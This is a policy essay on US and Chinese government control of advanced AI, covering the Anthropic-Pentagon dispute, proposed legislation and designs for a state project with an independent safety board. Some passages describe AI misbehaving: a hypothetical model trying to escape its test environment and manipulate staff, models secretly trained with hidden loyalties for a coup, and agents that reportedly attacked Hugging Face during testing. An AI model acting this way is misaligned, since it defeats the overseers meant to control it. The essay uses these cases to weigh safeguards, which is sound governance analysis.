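The government can use a model in secret without owning it. A developer can install a copy on a closed government network, where outsiders cannot see what officials ask it to do. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a version of its model Claude, for this purpose. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling. OpenAI announced an agreement in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Press reports that month claimed that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, but did not establish what the model contributed.

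The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company drop these limits, and also to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

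Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal determination followed on 3 March. In a later brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argued that this order of events showed the Pentagon had chosen its conclusion before looking for reasons.

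### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law, 10 USC 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused this law, and permanently barred it from enforcing the designation made under that law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

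The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

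The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installing it, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

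The two courts had the same facts but also disagreed about the motive for the order. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court attributed the order to Anthropic refusing a contract term, not to its public statements. The court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before excluding a supplier, but called this a harmless error.

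Anthropic has asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the judges to grant it because the full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but Anthropic remains free to sell to everyone else.

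The Pentagon therefore won the power to exclude Anthropic but did not get the unrestricted model it had asked for. The former officials pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. The ruling may affect other developers more. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use a law meant for hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

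### How far could the government go under existing law?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders before those of other customers. This power resembles the priority ratings that Groves fought for in 1942. A president could probably use it to give a defence project priority for chips or computing time.

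It is less clear that he could use the Act to change a model. Under the current rules, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that Claude without its limits is a new product, while the Pentagon could call it the same product on different terms. No court has decided this. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

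Outright seizure would be harder. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike in wartime, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A clause in the military draft law lets a president seize a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and a court might not extend it to model weights. The government would also have to pay the owners fair compensation.

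Procurement is easier to use because the government can choose its suppliers and set terms. But it gives little control over a company that can do without federal contracts.

Under export controls, the US Commerce Department can require a licence before a developer sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign employees at home, which could disrupt a laboratory that relies on researchers from other countries. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the department required licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers got round their safeguards, but this comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. In any case, an export licence requirement would not stop a company from using its models at home.

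Existing secrecy law is poorly suited to AI. A developer can avoid invention secrecy orders by protecting its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Ordinary classification does not cover work a company does for itself. The Restricted Data category would cover a model's description of a nuclear weapon, but not the model's general design. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret from the moment it exists, and opponents could raise the free-speech question the courts left open in the *Progressive* case.

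A president who wanted to run an AI company against its will would therefore probably need help from Congress. He would need much less help if the company were willing. Under existing laws, the Pentagon could pay the company to develop a model, and could classify the work and put it in a special access programme.

### Mandatory review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. Gottheimer announced their American AI Security Act on 18 September, and they introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

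Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before first releasing them and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to judge whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

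Gottheimer argues that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances for this job. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, which knows more about hacking than any outside auditor. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would be inspecting tools it might want to use. This could give it a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability, and its reasoning would often be secret.

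A review before release could also come too late, because a company might use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would cover development and internal use as well.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the American AI Security Act will have to reintroduce it, and it will compete with many other proposals. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that House members proposed a "kill switch" law in July, after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes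 several proposals that would give the government direct power over developers.

| Proposal | Status in November 2026 | Main new power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in June | The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for it | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
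| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Advanced development would stop until a new federal safety agency existed |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned, according to press reports | Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties |

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. But Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump, who has said that regulation must not stifle AI, can veto any of these bills. To override a veto, Democrats would need all their own members and about 31 Republicans in a full House, as well as 11 Republicans in the Senate.

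Congressional committees can investigate without the president's approval. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas. According to Lau and colleagues, the planned subjects include companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and chip exports. The new majority may therefore learn a good deal about AI programmes well before it can change the laws that govern them.

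### State direction in China

Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build most of China's leading models too, and they often publish the weights. The state sets the overall direction. In 2017 the government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in January 2025 it created a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion).

Chinese officials have stronger legal powers than American ones. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret. The state can also gain unusual rights over a company by owning a small share of it. In 2021, for example, a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary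 and appointed a director.

These powers do not amount to a single government project. China's rules on generative AI deal largely with political content and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Chinese developers also compete hard with one another. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials direct a company's research, because a company that received such an order could not safely complain about it in court in the way Anthropic did.

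China reportedly has at least one secret programme to develop technology that advanced AI depends on. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced chips, and that some recruits worked there under false names. The machine had not yet produced working chips. If the report is accurate, the state has applied Manhattan Project methods to chipmaking equipment while leaving AI models mostly to companies.

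The US government has some control over China's progress because Chinese companies want American chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In November the department issued a rule against renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, as Chinese developers had been doing.

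### What public evidence cannot show

No public evidence shows that the American or Chinese government is secretly training frontier models on the scale of the leading companies. This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that neither is doing so, because the Pentagon, for example, could run such a project as a waived programme.

A very large AI programme would be harder to hide because it would need huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers, a great deal of electricity and many researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. But, as at Oak Ridge, these signs would reveal the site and not its purpose. A government could also rent the computing power from a company that already had a good reason to own it.

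A smaller programme could leave hardly any trace. An agency that received a finished model could train it further on secret data, or remove its limits, with far less computing power than the developer used to build it. Outsiders cannot rule this out or count how many agencies have tried it. The public learned about the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic largely because the company refused them and went to court, and a developer that agreed to the same terms could have done so without the public finding out.

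## Should a government run advanced AI development, and under what safeguards?

No government has publicly set up a centralised AI project. People who want more state control disagree about who should own the technology and what it should be for. The strongest argument for a government-run project is that it could better protect powerful models from theft. Opponents fear that it would provoke rivals and give a president too much power. The most detailed published design includes an independent board that could stop training, but secrecy would weaken several of the design's safeguards.

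### The case for a state-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as a sign that the government may want much more control. The commission proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, equivalent to the one Groves obtained for the Manhattan Project in 1942. It did not say who would decide whether a system was safe to build.

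Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument for a government project in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within a few years and to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He thought that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that companies racing one another would have no time to make it safe, whereas a single American project with a comfortable lead could slow down when it ran into trouble. He also trusted a government with courts, elections and a chain of command more than a chief executive.

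Some executives are sympathetic to government-run AI development. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not expect this to happen soon.

Aschenbrenner's point that a lead makes caution possible is consistent with the race models. But someone still has to choose caution, and Los Alamos did not slow down even after the Americans learned how far behind Germany was.

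### Public ownership

Other people want the state to own AI so that voters control it rather than a few rich men. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. He points out that some researchers think their own products might kill everyone, yet keep building them. The public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot tell whether these warnings are sincere or a way to attract investors. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the government should pay the owners nothing and could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies.

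The law is a serious obstacle to this plan. The Act gives the government priority as a customer but doesn't let it take ownership, and any seizure would require fair payment. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security agencies. If the executive branch owned the companies, those agencies might get even easier access to their models.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand half their shares to a public fund as a one-time tax, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens. Sanders argues that the companies built their models from the writing, art, code and conversations of many generations. Reason replies that influence does not create ownership, since every inventor draws on earlier work. This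 is a reasonable answer to a claim on the profits but a weaker one to the demand for a veto over dangerous decisions, because the government could obtain that veto through regulation without owning anything.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government a smaller stake of 5%. He suggests that governments could hold non-voting shares in companies that benefit from public computing power or defence contracts, and put the returns into a fund for worker retraining or public access to AI. Citizens would share in the profits but have no control over the models. The government would also have a financial reason to let the companies grow, which could make it a more lenient regulator.

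### Private development under light rules

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects both outright government ownership of AI companies ("hard" nationalisation) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people find out which ideas work through competition. If the government co-owned AI companies, he says, officials would have to decide which firms, technical methods and uses to support, and their mistakes would hold back the whole industry. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with a colleague for R Street, opposes the September bill to ban superintelligence for similar reasons.

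Thierer's argument is persuasive for products whose failures are minor and hurt mainly the seller. It is less persuasive when a model harms outsiders before it is sold, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Thierer could answer that general rules on testing would cover such cases, but that would bring him fairly close to those who want strict regulation of private companies.

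In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, doubt that light regulation can last. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to military power. If they are right, the practical question is what form state control should take.

### A project shared with allies

The United States could also build advanced AI with friendly countries and companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks such a partnership would have more legitimacy than a project run by one state or by large technology firms, and would be less threatening to others. He would begin with a pilot, increase investment if it worked, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

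Belfield believes countries would join because they need advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear-related equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The partners could therefore offer chips to countries that accepted their rules and refuse them to others. Belfield acknowledges that his plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need vast computing power. If better algorithms let a small group train a dangerous model cheaply, control over chips would be much less useful.

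The Manhattan Project was a partnership between allies, and its history is discouraging for a joint AI project. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Britain had a veto over the bomb's use but gave its consent after the Americans had made their plans, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Allies in an AI project would need rights that would still hold if American policy changed, such as control of some of the data centres.

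### Refusing to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for a state project also counts against it. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has good reason to stop the United States from building it first, by force if necessary. They also think that haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. A government that did keep control might become powerful enough to end democracy at home.

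Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the country should race whatever its rival does. But if racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI, the country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. People who favour a race think that winning it would be fairly safe, but Katzke and Futerman disagree.

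Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to gain dominance through AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence that begins with spying and cyberattacks and could escalate to attacks on data centres. Barnett and Scher object that this deterrence would be stable only if countries could see one another's projects clearly. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in. A state project that succeeded in keeping out Chinese spies would therefore remove this kind of stability.

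Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them. They rate the dangers of four possible paths as follows:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light rules for companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
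| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and they reflect a belief that developers do not know how to control very advanced systems. Someone more optimistic about control would change the ratings in the first column, but would need a separate argument to lower the high ratings for war and authoritarian rule under a national project.

### Can a state keep its models from being stolen?

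The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the most capable governments, whose spy agencies may recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level.

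A government could provide guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, and counterintelligence officers. It could also require two people to approve any sensitive action, as the NSA did after its contractor Edward Snowden took many secret documents in 2013. But background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Other researchers might refuse to live under such rules. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

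Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks this problem is manageable because most employees never need to read a frontier model's full weights. Only the small groups who do would have to work under the strictest rules. This means the government could help private companies protect their weights without taking over their research, so the risk of theft is a better argument for state protection than for state ownership. State control does not guarantee security either, since Fuchs and Hall spied from inside an Army laboratory.

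No known method reliably protects a model once its owner connects it to the internet. Rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. A state project could avoid this by keeping its best systems offline, but it would give up most of their commercial and scientific benefits.

### Executives, presidents and competence

In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that AI executives, like a president who can order a nuclear attack alone, have too much responsibility for one person. She adds that a president at least has a mandate from voters. Congress can impeach him, the vice president and cabinet can declare him unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order. An executive who releases a dangerous model answers mainly to investors. Gibbons wants rules that bind every company.

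Executives' power is limited because they compete with one another, need customers, and have no police or army. A president who controlled the country's most capable AI would also have an army, so moving AI into government could remove one check while adding another. Anton Leicht expects governments to take control anyway, because they have usually absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. In *Locked Down*, he warns against putting frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, and calls for security measures that spread some of the power.

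The Manhattan Project is the standard evidence that a government can run this kind of programme well. But it began as a government effort, and companies now have most of the expertise and equipment for frontier AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most important difference between the two. A state AI project would therefore probably consist of companies working under contract, as the commission proposed in 2024. Groves relied on contractors too, but he could check with Bush, Conant and the project's own laboratories whether the work made sense. Without similar advisers, the government could end up depending on contractors and managers who have reasons to be optimistic, as the Navy did with its A-12 aircraft.

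### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Ord advises reading the bomb's history for hints, not as a map. This is useful advice for AI because some parts of the comparison work much better than others. The comparison works best for the industrial plant each technology needs. Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A government can find and inspect a site like that, much as it can a uranium plant.

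Inspectors would learn less inside a data centre than inside a uranium plant. At the plant, they can measure how enriched the uranium is and so distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a data centre leaves no physical trace of whether its chips ran a permitted or a forbidden calculation. New monitoring features on the chips might help, but they would take time to develop and install.

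The products differ even more. A government can count its bombs and lock them up, and Truman could stop the use of further bombs in August 1945 because the armed forces still had custody of them. A government cannot recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied the file. Gibbons explains that nuclear-armed states try to keep their weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. A country that locked up its AI as it does its warheads would lose the medical research, software and other civilian uses that most people want AI for.

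The bomb also changed a country's position at once, because even a crude one made it a nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value increases gradually. If so, a race to "acquire" AGI may have no clear finish, and a government might never find a natural moment to end an emergency project.

Governments and companies will make many decisions about using AI. Within a year, a developer may train a model, let it write code for the next one, connect it to the internet, sell it to the public and lend it to an army. Any of these steps could be dangerous. A single approval before release, like a single presidential order, would not cover most of them.

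### A design with an independent board

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to work out how a US government project could limit its own risks. She does not say whether the government should set one up. She wants the project to keep checking whether it is on course to control systems more capable than people, and to remain willing to stop if it is not.

Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding. She contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which could only advise and whose four physicists were not full members. She prefers to model appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations,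 so her closest comparison for binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set safety rules that reactor operators must follow. Congress would have to pass a law to give the AI board its authority.

The board would have the power to block a large training run or stop the project from using a finished model. It would judge only technical safety and leave military and diplomatic strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two overlap, because people who fear losing to China may accept more risk. She also proposes:

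- a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe and has no part in building the models
- internal auditors, perhaps under their own inspector general
- an intelligence office, separate from the builders, that tracks rivals' progress
- a laboratory that develops ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement

Under one proposal, technical teams would report to project leaders every few months, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, the proposal includes a system like CRITIC, which carries urgent warnings to the president. CRITIC started in 1959 and, in its first year, cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

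### One training run, step by step

Suppose Congress has created this project, and its managers want to train a model with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of the last one. They say they must start next month because China is close behind.

The intelligence office has to judge whether that is true. It has no stake in the training run, so it has less reason to exaggerate. But if its evidence is highly classified, few people can challenge it, and the board, whose remit excludes rivalry with China, may never see it. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos likewise did not see the evidence discovered in Strasbourg.

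Next, the technical teams must give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The separate risk team adds its own estimate. Suppose the board accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes at least four checkpoints for each model: before the main training, after it, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets wider access to other systems. If the risks are independent, one model carries a total risk of about 4%, and five such models about 18%. The board therefore needs to set a risk limit for the whole project as well as for the next step.

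Secrecy would make both documents less reliable. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests, and so could not catch the mistakes that are likely when methods for testing AI are so new. Strict compartmentalisation could also keep one team from learning about a fault that another had found. At Oak Ridge it kept plant workers from knowing that the solutions they handled could start a chain reaction.

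The board then votes, and the design requires a supermajority, which might mean four votes on a five-member board. If the project is public and the board says no, the managers must accept the decision or defy it openly. In a waived programme, most members of Congress would not know about the vote. A president could ignore the result there or remove the members who opposed him, and outsiders might not notice for years. Board members could also come to share the project's ambitions, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did, and there would be no informed outsiders to argue with them.

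Suppose the board approves a training run and, two weeks in, a junior engineer sees signs that the model is trying to get out of its test environment. Under the design, she can have the run stopped through a single designated colleague, who stays away from the model so that it cannot manipulate him. She might have an hour to justify the pause. Extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any production worker can stop the line. The president could also order a halt.

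A spy or saboteur could misuse the same power, so a very secretive project might let staff request a pause but not order one. That would protect better against sabotage but be slower in an emergency. The engineer might also miss the danger if the list of warning signs was classified above her clearance.

Managers now decide it was a false alarm and want to resume the run. The engineer disagrees and takes her objection to a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three experts from outside her chain of command hear the case and must resolve it, which is more than most such channels offer. Someone else can speak for her to keep her anonymous, and she can appeal. But if only eight people had access to that part of the run, her managers could easily guess who had complained. They might then find a reason to question her security clearance, and courts rarely review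 clearance decisions.

Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but they might not be able to prove that a risk nobody has seen before meets that standard. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Once the model is finished, managers will want it to help with research. If it made the work 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking the results. The design therefore sets a firm limit on how much AI may speed up the project. Outsiders could not tell whether managers were respecting this limit, or even that the model existed, unless an auditor could report to Congress.

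### How much would the project need to hide?

The project would have good reason to keep its weights, its most valuable training methods and its intelligence sources secret. It could still publish its existence, the names of its board members, its risk limits and the results of its votes. After Hiroshima, the Smyth Report similarly separated what people could discuss from what remained secret. Publishing this information would reveal something about American progress to China, but it would let the board appeal to Congress and voters if a president overruled it.

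If the project stopped because of an imminent danger, Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and have the United States tell China, offer evidence that China could check, and begin negotiating a treaty. The United States would give up the advantage of secrecy in the hope of persuading China to stop too.

Her rules would be hard to follow in a project created to win a race. She concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far more capable than today's, so honest compliance would probably mean long pauses. But the commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project wanted speed, and a president who had promised victory over China would face strong pressure to replace a board that kept refusing permission.

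### Safeguards against a seizure of power

The design barely addresses the danger that the project's own leaders could use AI to take over the country. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the wider problem of concentrated power from her paper, but she wants emergency plans for an attempted coup, including shutting down the systems or calling in the military. Such plans would do little if the plotter were the president or the person in charge of the shutdown.

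Coups have normally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials. Plotters might openly build systems that obey only them, or secretly train a model to favour them while it appears to serve everyone. They might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons that nobody else could counter.

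Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent teams should examine each model, its training data and its training code for hidden loyalties. Security measures should stop senior leaders from accessing an unrestricted version, and several institutions should have access to the most advanced capabilities. Davidson's team also suggests that the armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup.

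In the imagined project, the director could not change the training data without approval from a second person in another office. Congress and the inspector general would have models about as capable as the director's and could use them to look for tampering. No single official could obtain a copy of a model with its limits removed.

These measures have drawbacks. Every institution with access is another target for spies, although an institution could use a model on the project's own computers without receiving the weights. A model that refuses unlawful orders may also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and the Pentagon treated the possibility of refusals during an operation as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Buying from several suppliers would be difficult if the government had already merged the country's leading developers into one project. Partly for this reason, Davidson and his colleagues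 advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Audits would also need protection from the project's secrecy rules. An auditor checking an AI system for hidden loyalties has to see its training data and code, which are among the project's most closely guarded secrets. If the project's director decides who gets clearance, he can choose his own auditors or dismiss one who finds something. Congress would have to require by law that someone else appoint the auditors and control their access.

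## What can AI researchers who object achieve?

Staff who objected have made AI companies drop one military contract, change the wording of another and release former employees from promises of silence. Most of these gains depended on publicity and a competitive job market, and Google reversed the best-known one within seven years. Staff would have much less influence if the work became classified, and perhaps if AI systems took over most of the research.

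### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, started in 2017, that uses AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google joined that year without announcing it. Some employees found out and told their colleagues, and the press reported it in March 2018. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

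In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The protesters therefore won their first demand and part of their second.

Nine Google engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a way to isolate computers from outside networks, which the company needed to win classified work. Managers postponed the feature, but Google eventually built it.

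The Pentagon lost little, because other contractors, notably Palantir, took over the work. Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with large technology companies, including Google, to run commercial AI on classified networks (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

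Google's staff had probably lost bargaining power in the meantime. The company cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed around 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its competitors were also taking military contracts by then, so an engineer who objected had fewer alternative employers.

### "A Right to Warn"

The next dispute was about whether departing staff could criticise the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it would not take their shares to enforce such promises.

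That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

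- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no withholding of earned pay to punish it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The fourth request was the most ambitious because it would have let employees decide when internal channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that a careless employee would publish something useful to hackers. OpenAI had already conceded on equity, so the letter's main effect was probably on legislators, who took up the idea that employees should be able to report a danger even when no law has been broken.

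### The letters of 2026

When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026 over limits on Claude, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands too. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement anyway. A few days later, after complaints from staff and customers, it added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted the deal had been rushed. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

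In April hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued, correctly, that they could not find out what the military did with a model once it was on a classified network. Google made its agreement anyway.

The largest of these efforts was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Companies endorsed it too, which is unusual for an employee protest, but endorsing a letter is much easier than delaying a model. The request was also harder to grant than the one Google's employees made over Project Maven. Google could leave Maven on its own, but a company that slows down its research alone may lose customers and staff to a faster rival.

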